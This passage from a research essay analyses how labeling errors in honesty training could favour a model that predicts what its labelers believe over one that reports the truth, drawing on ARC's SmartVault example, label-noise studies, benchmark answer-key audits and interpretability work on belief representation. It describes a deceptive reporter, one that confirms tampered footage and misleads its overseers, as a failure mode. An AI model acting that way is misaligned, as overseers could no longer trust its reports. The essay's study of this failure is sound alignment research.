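This resembles the choice between telling the truth and predicting labelers. The digit's shape corresponds to the truth, and the watermarks to clues about when a labeler will make a mistake. The comparison suggests that a model will take longer to start predicting human beliefs if labelers make many unrelated kinds of mistakes, because it has more to learn. It also suggests that a smaller training set can be safer than a larger one with the same error rate.

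The theory's ideal learner switches rules abruptly, but the networks in the experiment shifted gradually and used a mixture of the two rules around the switching point. In the earlier example, a model trained on data with about 200 errors might therefore copy some of its labelers' mistakes and report the truth elsewhere.

### Where gradient descent departs from the accounting

The accounting treats training as if it compared every possible reporter and chose according to Bayes' rule, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network a little at a time. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider it "likely false" that training real networks amounts to Bayesian sampling. They endorse the weaker idea that, among regions of parameter space with similar loss, training is more likely to end up in the larger ones. On this view,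 if two reporters have similar loss, training is more likely to produce the one that more parameter settings implement.

They also show how hard such a head start would be to measure. They estimate that the chance of getting Pythia 31M, a small language model, by drawing its parameters at random is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. The simplest version of their method usually gives estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude, so they had to develop corrections. A lead of 1,000 bits is only about 300 orders of magnitude, so it could easily be smaller than the error in the estimate.

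Ordinary regularization, the standard way of discouraging complicated solutions, isn't enough to impose the desired bias. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that regularization usually penalizes large parameters, but the length of a description also depends on how precisely each parameter is specified. A network can have small parameters and still store a lot of information in their later decimal places.

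Another difference is that a Bayesian learner gains nothing from reading the same label twice, while gradient descent adjusts the network on every pass through the data, and developers often make several passes. *You Are What You Eat* suggests that more training steps can have an effect similar to adding data, so two hundred errors might matter more after ten passes than after one.

Stopping training early can limit the effect of labeling errors, since a network may learn the correct answers before it learns the mistakes. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on four-digit addition with some wrong labels, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum on nearly all the mislabeled problems, although they had never seen those sums in training. They began to memorize the wrong labels only later, so if training had stopped in time, the errors would have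 had almost no effect on the answers.

Researchers have also found exceptions to this order. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic learned the wrong labels faster than the right ones when every training step used the whole dataset. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that larger, deeper networks sorting pictures of cats and dogs reached their best accuracy on new pictures only after memorizing all the random labels, so stopping earlier would have made them less accurate.

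In the addition and picture experiments, the errors had no pattern that would help with new questions, so a network could memorize them without changing its general behavior. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) shows that networks can learn a pattern in the errors when there is one. In most runs, networks memorized randomly chosen wrong labels for handwritten digits but could not predict fresh errors on new images. In one extreme condition, every training label was a randomly chosen wrong digit, and the networks learned the only regularity, which was that the label was never the true digit. They named the right digit on just 0.5% of new images, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Their predictions still contained information about the true digit, which the networks needed in order to avoid it.

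A network probably learns predictable labeling errors earlier when they are common and simple, so early stopping protects less against such errors than against random ones.

### The margin of error

Christiano and colleagues discuss how many labeling errors training can tolerate in an appendix to their report for the Alignment Research Center. Expressed in bits, the limit they describe is the head start divided by the gain per error. A 1,000-bit head start and a gain of 5 bits per error give a limit of 200 errors.

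They say, for example, that developers who need only 10,000 labels to train a truthful reporter can clearly tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Developers who want to collect a billion labels without a single mistake need an error rate of about 1 in a billion.

Both figures are meant to produce a dataset with no errors, which is stricter than the accounting requires if the truthful reporter has a head start. If the head start gave a margin of 200 errors, training could tolerate an error rate of 2% with 10,000 labels, or 1 in 5 million with a billion labels. The stricter figures make sense when nobody knows how large the head start is. Even then, 1 in 10,000 is only a borderline target for 10,000 labels, because it leaves a 63% chance of at least one error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 10%.

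Christiano and colleagues think human labelers may be able to achieve an error rate of 1 in a billion with "realistic levels of care and paranoia", partly because they can skip any question on which they aren't extremely confident. The requirement also covers only predictable errors, not random slips.

If the human-belief predictor has the head start, there is no margin at all, and developers would first have to change the training method.

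### Reducing the number and cost of errors

Developers who train on human labels can try to make predictable errors rarer or reduce the effect of each one. Christiano and colleagues propose four ways to do this.

The simplest option is the forgiving loss, which penalizes only clearly worse answers. It doesn't protect against labelers' confident errors, which are the ones that matter most in the SmartVault. For example, a person who trusts the hacked footage might reject a truthful report that the diamond is gone.

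To catch such mistakes, developers could train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong. The critic might mention that someone could have looped the footage. If the person then becomes unsure and declines to judge, the error never enters the training data. Christiano and colleagues expect such criticism to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what happened, what people will think happened and how the two differ.

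The critic's warnings help only if people take the true ones seriously. A labeler who has never heard of an attack may dismiss an accurate warning about it as far-fetched. Christiano also considered the opposite risk, that a model might learn to invent elaborate stories about how people are mistaken. Training wouldn't penalize such a model as long as its stories were plausible enough, though he argued that training wouldn't favor such a model either if the inductive bias was already right. Also, if the critic raises a plausible warning about every question, labelers will abstain on most questions and too little training data will remain.

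Developers could also try to train the reporter on fewer examples. At the same error rate, 10,000 labels contain a hundredth as many mistakes as a million. But Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of doing this could favor the human-belief predictor. For example, if the reporter shares parameters with the network that forecasts the footage, it may more easily reuse whatever that network has learned about people.

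They also expect truthful reporters to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translating the model's knowledge into human terms is complicated. In an example with invented numbers, Christiano puts the translation at 10,000 bits. A yes-or-no label gives a learner that doesn't yet know the rule at most one bit on average, so learning that translation from scratch would take at least 10,000 labels. A pretrained language model may need far fewer because it already knows most of the language.

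The remaining proposal is to look for the labeling errors that lead training to produce the human-belief predictor. If a handful of errors determine which reporter training produces, they should have an unusually large influence on that reporter's behavior. Developers could look for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's answers would change if a particular training example were missing. They would start from situations where the two reporters are known to disagree, trace the human-belief predictor's answers back to the training examples that caused them, and discard those examples or relabel them more carefully.

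Finding and relabeling influential mistakes works best when the errors are few. Finding 200 such mistakes in 200,000 labels is plausible, but thousands of ordinary-looking mistakes might each have too little influence to stand out. Relabeling also fails if the new labelers repeat the original mistake, as they did with Christiano's hidden chair. Throwing out surprising labels could remove correct ones, because a correct label on a rare case of camera tampering would look surprising too, and such labels are among the most useful for teaching a model to report tampering.

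### A second, more careful labeler

Christiano also suggested using careful labels to penalize the human-belief predictor directly. In a simple labeling process, a person would answer questions about what is going on. A more careful process would use camera footage, answers from many people and help from AI systems to determine the truth as accurately as possible. The training set would deliberately include cases where the careful process catches a mistake made by the simple one. He suggested adding about one such case for every ten questions that the simple process answers correctly.

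A model that predicts the simple labeler will get all the corrected labels wrong, while a truthful reporter will match them. Each corrected label might then favor the truthful reporter by several bits, the opposite of a predictable error's effect.

But a model could learn to predict the careful labeler instead. Christiano put this third option at 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for predicting the simple labeler and 10,000 for answering honestly. If each correction counts for 5 bits, 200 corrections are enough to favor predicting the careful labeler over predicting the simple one. More corrections would not close the remaining 8,000-bit gap between answering honestly and predicting the careful labeler, because the two agree on every label. Christiano hoped that his two-stage training would cancel this disadvantage, but he called the assumptions behind that calculation "somewhat-heroic".

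Christiano and colleagues give a concrete example of the problem. Suppose a person operating the vault deliberately tampers with the camera, then labels the result truthfully. The operator exploits flaw 9 of a hundred software flaws that people might think of. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them and concludes that the footage is genuine. A reporter that predicts what the observer believes will get this label wrong.

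But another reporter could check for all hundred flaws using only concepts that people already have. It would detect flaw number 9 and match the operator's labels. Correcting the labels would then have replaced a reporter that predicts what careless people believe with one that predicts what very thorough people believe. The new reporter would still miss an attack that depends on a property of transistors that no human understands, even if the model had information about it.

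Developers could keep improving the labels by having AI systems teach the labelers new science. Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may discover things with less computing power than any process that produces explanations for people. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If computing power is limited, the model could continue to outperform even the best-informed labelers.

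In its review of outside proposals, the Alignment Research Center considered training on a series of labelers, each more careful than the last, in the hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn to predict a labeler somewhat better than any in the series who could still be fooled. Marking each label with the quality of its labeler doesn't solve this. The easiest way to match all the labels may be to model how labelers of each quality behave, and there is no particular reason to expect such a model to tell the truth when developers ask for a quality that no real labeler has.

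Better labelers are still worth having because they remove errors, and a model that predicts their judgments will mislead people less often than one that predicts a careless observer's. But the counterexamples show that better labels alone don't make such a model honest.

### Filtering unreliable labels

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested how much discarding doubtful labels helps. They had a small language model, the teacher, label questions for a larger one, the student. They trained a separate small network to score each label from 0 to 1 for correctness, using the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. The network's training questions had known answers and usually came from a different dataset with the same format. The student then trained only on the labels with the highest scores.

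They tried this on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. For comparison, they trained some students on the same number of randomly selected teacher labels, and others on the same number of labels from the datasets' answer keys. The table gives some of the students' scores, as percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Before training | Random teacher labels | Filtered teacher labels | Answer key |
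|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge, filtering the labels gave nearly all the benefit of training on the answer key, even though the Qwen teacher scored only 52.6% on the test questions. In chess, the larger Qwen student did better with filtered labels than with the answer key, but the OLMo student still scored 13 points lower with filtered labels.

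Of the labels the filter kept, 98% were correct in general knowledge, 95% in chess and 69% in the mathematics experiment shown in the table. Some of the apparent errors in chess were harmless, because a strong chess program often rated the teacher's move above the official answer. Even the 2% error rate in general knowledge means 200 mistakes in 10,000 labels, which is the entire margin in the earlier example if all of them are predictable. That rate is also 200 times the 1 in 10,000 that Christiano and colleagues use as an illustration.

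The errors left after filtering may also be worse than average. The filter removes labels when the teacher's activations contain signs of a mistake, so it is more likely to miss a misconception that the teacher holds firmly, and a student could learn to predict that misconception. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it measured students' accuracy and not whether they reported their own beliefs.

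Stricter filtering is possible, but it can discard most of the labels. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the threshold so that an estimated upper limit on the error rate stayed below 10%, and kept only 16.1% of the labels. The filter also tended to select easier chess puzzles. In honesty training, a similar preference for easy questions would remove many labeling errors but leave the student with fewer examples of the hard cases in which the truth and the labeler's belief differ.

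The method needs some questions with reliable answers to begin with, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. A filter for noisy human labels would need a different source of evidence, since developers can't read a person's activations.

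## How do error rates depend on what the model knows and its labelers do not?

How much a labeler's errors favor a model that predicts human beliefs depends on what the model knows as well as on the error rate. Suppose doctors mislabel 6% of a set of medical questions. All of those errors favor predicting the doctors if the model knows the correct answers and can foresee the mistakes, but none do if it shares all of the doctors' mistakes.

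On yes-or-no questions, the disagreement rate a depends on three quantities:

a = ek + (1 − e)m

- e is the labelers' error rate.
- k is the share of their errors on which the model believes the right answer.
- m is the share of their correct answers that the model disbelieves.

The first term, ek, is the share of labels that penalize the model for being right. If the model can predict a share q of those labels, labelers' mistakes favor the human-belief predictor on a share ekq of the training questions. This share can't exceed the raw error rate, e, and may be far lower.

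The second term counts correct labels that the model disbelieves. These mostly teach the model facts, as in the example of the canceled meeting.

### When a model overtakes its labelers

Suppose doctors label 1,000 yes-or-no medical questions and get 60 wrong. The table shows a model as it improves from well below the doctors' level to well above it. All the numbers are invented.

| Model's level | Model's errors | Correct labels the model disbelieves | Wrong labels where the model is right | Disagreement rate |
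|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the doctors | 355 | 300 | 5 | 30.5% |
| Equal to the doctors | 60 | 20 | 20 | 4% |
| Above the doctors | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3% |
| Far above the doctors | 6 | 0 | 54 | 5.4% |

The doctors' error rate is 6% in every row. In the first row, 60 labels correct a wrong answer for each one that penalizes a right answer. In the last row, every label that disagrees with the model penalizes a right answer.

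The two kinds of disagreement are equally common exactly when the model and the doctors make the same number of errors. Shared mistakes add equally to both totals, so any difference between the totals comes from questions that only one of them gets wrong. When the model makes fewer errors than the doctors, most of their disagreements are the doctors' mistakes.

The disagreement rate falls and then rises, which makes it a poor warning sign by itself. As it drops from 4% to 3%, the number of labels that penalize right answers grows from 20 to 30. A developer who watches only the disagreement rate might conclude that the labels and the model are converging.

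The model probably also gets better at predicting the doctors' mistakes. A model that knows why a diagnosis is correct, and has read many case reports in which doctors missed it, has the information it needs to predict when doctors will miss it again.

### Three invented domains

Suppose that labelers are wrong on 1% of arithmetic questions, 6% of medical questions and 25% of questions about specialist research. In each domain, the model knows the right answer to half of the questions that labelers get wrong, shares their errors on the other half, and makes no other errors. These figures are also invented. With q = 0.8 and s = 0.01 as before, the break point is about 1.2%, and 10,000 questions in each domain give the following results.

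| Domain | Labeler error rate | Disagreement rate | Labels that only the human-belief predictor matches | Labels that only the truthful reporter matches | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1% | 0.5% | 40 | 100 | Truthful reporter |
| Medicine | 6% | 3% | 240 | 97 | Human-belief predictor |
| Specialist research | 25% | 12.5% | 1,000 | 88 | Human-belief predictor |

Only arithmetic stays below the break point. It would stay there even if the model knew the answer to every question its labelers got wrong, because the disagreement rate would then be 1%. The model passes the break point in medicine once it can correct about 21% of its labelers' errors, and in specialist research once it can correct 5%.

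These results depend on using the same q and s in every domain. With s = 0.001, all three domains would be above the break point. The order of the domains could also change, because mistakes in specialist research might mostly be slips in long calculations, which are hard to foresee. If q were only 0.05 there, the break point would be about 17%, and telling the truth would fit the research labels better despite the 25% error rate.

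### Errors in published answer keys

Researchers have measured some error rates on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, because outsiders can check the answer keys. For several years the most popular benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. Their paper, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.49% of all the test's questions contained errors, including unclear questions as well as wrong keys.

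The error rate varied widely between subjects. It was 57% in virology, where the answer key was wrong on about a third of the questions. It was above 20% in college chemistry and logical fallacies, and above 10% in professional law, formal logic and several others.

A knowledge gap explains little of this variation. Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys were simple, such as one about what a pandemic is, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the test's creators made a mistake when extracting the questions from a textbook. In college chemistry, software had sometimes turned the second line of a question into option A and dropped option D. Errors like these are weak evidence of what the question writers believed.

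The virology labels would still have penalized knowledgeable models. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. But in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized the published answer keys, which would let them match wrong labels without predicting what anyone believes.

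*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was meant to be much harder. Subject experts around the world contributed its 2,500 questions. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's developers later did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

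Hurried review partly explains the errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify it fully. Ríos puts more weight on question selection, because the developers wanted questions that leading models would fail. A model that answers correctly appears to fail when the answer key is wrong, so this selection favors questions with wrong keys.

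Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the developers keep for an exam only those on which a model's answer differs from the key. A model that answers 80% of the sound questions correctly leaves 190 of them in the exam, along with the 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the exam is faulty. If the model answers 95% correctly, only about 48 sound questions remain and more than half of the exam is faulty, even though the contributors' error rate is still 5%.

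### Physics, from undergraduate exercises to research

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, which covered the exam's physics questions and five other physics benchmarks. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields. They separated real mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from flaws in the questions or answer keys, and from correct answers that the grader had rejected.

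| Question set | Questions | Flawed questions or keys | Real mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 100 | 18 | 1 |
| PHYBench (up to Physics Olympiad level) | 100 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 86 | 8 |
| CritPt (research-level problems) | 56 | 21 | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50 | 30 | 2 |

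The rates of flawed questions range from 13% to 26% in the first three sets, which draw mainly on existing exercises, and from 38% to 60% in the three that experts wrote from scratch. This fits the idea that labelers make more mistakes in more specialized domains, but it is weak evidence because the reviewers didn't check all the sets in the same way. They checked every listed question in the last two sets but only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol always missed in the other four, so the true rates in those four could be higher.

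GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on every attempt. The reviewers blamed the model for 8 of those failures, the grader for 4, and the question or its key for 86. On well-defined physics problems, a strong 2026 model was close to the third row of the medical example, where labeler errors cause nearly all the remaining disagreements.

However, a flawed question doesn't always mean that the model knew better. One CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two common conventions to use for the spins, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model that picks a different convention from the answer key is marked wrong, but neither the model nor the labeler has a false belief about the physics. A truthful reporter could match such labels once it learned the convention.

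### A model that exposed its examiners' mistakes

Answer keys can be wrong even when leading specialists write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in areas of theoretical physics ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve without AI. The experts who contributed the problems also solved them, often by adapting calculations from their own recent papers.

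OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the contributors' solutions. When Chandra and colleagues took these cases back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in each case.

If developers had used the original solutions as training labels, training would have penalized Astra for being right in most of the cases where its answer differed from the label. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions they corrected, but even three would be 6% of the set, five times the break point in the invented example.

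The same solutions would have been good labels for weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the problems under the same conditions, and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Astra solved all but one of the problems that these models failed, so most of the labels for those problems were correct. The same labels can therefore teach one model and mislead another, so developers can cross the break point by reusing old labels for a new model.

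The experiment did not measure q because nobody asked Astra to guess the experts' answers. Subtle errors in a long calculation may be nearly impossible to predict, in which case they would act like random slips. Errors from a formula that everyone in the field misapplies would be much easier to predict.

### A domain where models still trail

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort.

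To produce the labels, ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Keeping only strongly confident judgments made after discussion raised agreement to 68%. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores.

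Nobody knows which proposals were really better, so agreement is the only available clue to the error rate. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two researchers independently find it with probability p. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% then corresponds to an error rate of about 13%, and agreement of 53% to about 38%. If researchers share some mistaken views, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and the real error rates will be higher.

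The labels in this domain are thus probably much less accurate than an arithmetic key, but that doesn't make the human-belief predictor a better fit. TASTE measures fairly directly whether a model can predict researchers' judgments, and even the best model predicts few of them. Baig and colleagues found that the models scored low because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs of proposals prompted by the same question, hiding it from the models raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points. In principle, a model could also score low because its judgment is better than the researchers'.

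Models might get better at predicting researchers' preferences before they get better at judging research. In one version of the test, the models saw examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, and a model that uses the examples this way is learning about the labelers rather than the proposals.

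Some sources of disagreement would also be easier for a model to learn to predict than others. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, which would be hard to predict. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize, and those expectations may be stable enough for a model to learn.

AI research is too broad a domain to have a single knowledge gap between models and people. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments one after another, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The score depended on the results of the experiments, not on anyone's opinion of the plan. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing power (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37 times). The tests used different models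 and tasks, so they don't show that one model is ahead of people at experiments and behind them at judging proposals. They do show that the measured gap can depend a lot on which part of research someone tests.

### Mistakes that come from inattention

The three-step account of failure assumes that labelers make predictable errors because they know too little, but they can also make them because they check too little. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied how people judge whether a summary is faithful to its source document. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the document supports every sentence, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that people approve a summary if most of its sentences are right.

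They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the judgments by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies the strict rule, so one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. The mean gives partial credit. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is about 0.67.

On two of four datasets, people's labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum, whichever model judged the sentences. In the largest dataset, with 20,000 summaries, the correlations for the most accurate judge were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two datasets, the mean did better for only three of the five judges. These weaker results don't rule out averaging, because a simulation by Zhang and colleagues showed that labels can involve a lot of averaging even when the two correlations differ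 only slightly.

The clearest evidence came from summaries that people had labeled faithful even though all five models marked at least one sentence as unsupported. Zhang and colleagues found that these made up between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the dataset. A reviewer checked the disputed sentences in up to 25 such summaries per dataset and found that between 50% and 89% were unsupported.

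The people who labeled these summaries had the source document and could have found the errors. The models that caught the errors had no special expertise and were small by 2026 standards, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, but they checked each sentence separately. The knowledge gap in such a case is between what the model detects and what the labeler detects, and it can appear long before the model knows more about the subject than the labeler does.

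A model could predict many of these mistakes from the simple rule that labelers tend to approve a long answer with one false sentence. In honesty training, such labels would reward a reporter for calling the answer accurate when the reporter has detected the false sentence. But the correlations are modest, so averaging explains only part of how people labeled the summaries, and a predictor that relied on averaging alone would often be wrong.

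Unlike ignorance, this cause of error is fairly easy to reduce. Labelers have less opportunity to average if they judge one sentence at a time. That doesn't remove the problem completely, because Zhang and colleagues, in a further test on two other datasets, found the same pattern within single sentences that made several claims.

### Do benchmark errors stand in for training-label errors?

Benchmark audits are the best public evidence about labelers' errors in different subjects, but they could overstate or understate the errors in honesty training.

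Several benchmarks overstate labeler error rates because of how their developers chose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam has many faulty answer keys because its developers selected questions that models failed. Developers of honesty training have no reason to prefer such questions, so they would avoid this problem. Many benchmark flaws are also unrelated to labelers' beliefs, such as the misplaced lines in MMLU's chemistry questions or the unstated convention in CritPt. Developers could fix most of these with better software and more careful wording.

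In other respects, a benchmark is a favorable case. Experts wrote the TheoPhysEval answer keys for problems close to their own research, and anyone could recompute the numerical answers. Ordinary training labels often come from people who have less expertise and less time per question, and who judge long answers as a whole. The summary labels that Zhang and colleagues examined are closer to these ordinary labels, and in one dataset 40% of the approved summaries were suspicious.

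Ansari and colleagues expect the two kinds of error to be connected. They warn that optimizing models for higher scores on flawed benchmarks risks penalizing correct reasoning, and they advise developers to expect some errors in training data too. The concern is reasonable, but they didn't examine any training data.

The answer-key audits also leave out part of what the break point depends on. Checking every disagreement between a model and its labels can reveal how often the model knew better, which gives ek. It can't find mistakes that the model shares, but those don't favor the human-belief predictor. To measure q and s as well, researchers would have to ask the model what answer it expects from the labelers, both on questions they got right and on questions they got wrong. The audits didn't include this step, so a measured error rate of 6% or 30% gives only an upper limit on the harm.

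### What choosing easy questions changes

ARC's plan for training a reporter uses only questions that labelers find easy, the reverse of the method behind Humanity's Last Exam. This should lower the error rate, but TASTE gives some idea of how much data it could remove. TASTE included pairs of proposals that answered the same question and that researchers had judged with strong confidence after discussion. Among these, requiring a two-point difference in score raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18.

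Suppose the doctors in the earlier example skip the 200 questions they feel least sure about, and those questions include 50 of their 60 mistakes. The other 800 questions contain 10 mistakes, an error rate of 1.25%. If the model can still correct half of those 10, the disagreement rate is about 0.6%, which is below the break point of 1.2%.

But the mistakes that remain of the original 60 are the ones doctors made with confidence, perhaps because most of them learned something that later turned out to be false. A model that has read the newer research might know the right answer in nine of the ten cases and predict the doctors' answer in all nine. The disagreement rate is then 1.1%, slightly above the break point of 0.99% for q = 1. Skipping the hard questions would have removed about nine tenths of the human-belief predictor's advantage in fit, but it would still fit better.

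"Easy" also has to mean easy to answer correctly. The virology question about pandemics only looked easy, and a summary that reads well only looks easy to judge. Labelers' confidence is a poor guide in such cases because nothing prompts them to check.

Even a perfect selection of easy questions only keeps the knowledge gap out of the training data and does not close it. If the doctors and the model both know the answers to all 800 remaining questions, the labels favor neither reporter. The model might then answer all 800 correctly and still respond to the 200 that the doctors skipped by reporting what a doctor would believe.

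## Does this failure require a scheming or strategic model?

The argument about training loss compares answers and labels, so it applies to any system that gives answers, whatever its goals. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the system later has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Even if the system had no plans, no memory from one piece of code to the next and no information about its own training, it could still learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code works.

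Labeling errors will push it in that direction if three conditions hold:

- The system knows something the labeler doesn't. Here, it detects some bugs that the engineer misses.
- It has a usable model of what the labeler believes, so it can foresee which of those bugs the engineer will miss.
- Training rewards the difference. Some of the missed bugs are in the training data, where the label "correct" penalizes the system for reporting them.

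None of these conditions involves a long-term goal or any awareness of training. The system doesn't need a concept of the engineer either, because it can predict the engineer's mistakes by associating certain kinds of bug with the label "correct".

Dishonesty can arise without the third condition. Friedl and colleagues prove a second theorem for an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator. They call this goal misgeneralization, but a "goal" in their framework is just whatever score an agent's answers would maximize. They say their results also apply to systems that aren't agents in the usual sense.

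### Where a model of human belief comes from

A language model learns a lot about human belief before honesty training begins. Knowing what a writer believed, including mistaken beliefs, helps the model predict the next word of a forum post or a student's essay. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse this knowledge.

In their view, preventing the reuse wouldn't solve the problem, because learning from scratch how people reason might still be simpler than learning to translate the predictor's knowledge honestly.

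One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor models every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They explain the changing counts with objects they have named, including one made of five cells that moves diagonally.

A truthful reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human-belief predictor stores only how people expect the objects to behave, and its description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the predictor can be both simpler and faster to run. Both reporters are procedures for turning information about cells into answers, and neither has a goal.

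In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano considers hiding information about people from a model so that it can't predict them. He grants that this would break his specific arguments for why honesty is hard to learn. But he expects the information to leak, because the objects people make reveal how they think, and the training questions and answers reveal how they understand the world. He also doesn't want safety to depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

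### Do models separate people's beliefs from the facts?

To report someone's false belief when it also has the correct information, a model has to keep the two separate. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested this in three families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the model read a short text in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, then completed a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup itself. After a few worked examples, the models completed the belief sentences with Anna's color 82% to 100% of the time and with the real color at most 3% of the time.

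Another test required the model to infer the belief. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about Carol's belief in 99% of cases. Models with 7 billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards, solved this test, while those with 3 billion were unreliable and tended to repeat the last color mentioned. A model would need the same kind of inference to predict what someone watching hacked footage will believe.

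To see how the models distinguish the two colors, Steele and colleagues copied small parts of a model's activations from one text to another. One part controlled which color the model named, and copying it changed answers about beliefs and answers about reality to a similar degree. A different part, at the end of the question, acted like a switch between belief and reality. Copying it from a text about another object made the model give Anna's color instead of the real one, or the reverse, in every test case, and the model never gave the other object's color.

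The models also use this switch in normal operation. Removing the part of OLMo-2 that selects beliefs reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

These results suggest that a model can have both answers available and that a small change can determine which one it gives. Honesty training on faulty labels might make such a change. Encouragingly, the models started out giving the real color 75% to 100% of the time when the question didn't specify belief or reality. However, the texts always stated the facts, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can separate a labeler's belief from something the model has worked out for itself.

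A model may also represent other people's beliefs less reliably than it represents the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that read both from models' activations as they processed stories about false beliefs. The representation of the facts stayed fairly stable when the wording changed, but that of a character's belief was sensitive even to changes that shouldn't matter.

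Models can repeat a false belief without any apparent attempt to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models often move toward an answer asserted in the prompt, whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief. If an apparently reliable source contradicts the user, they give the source's answer more often than the user's.

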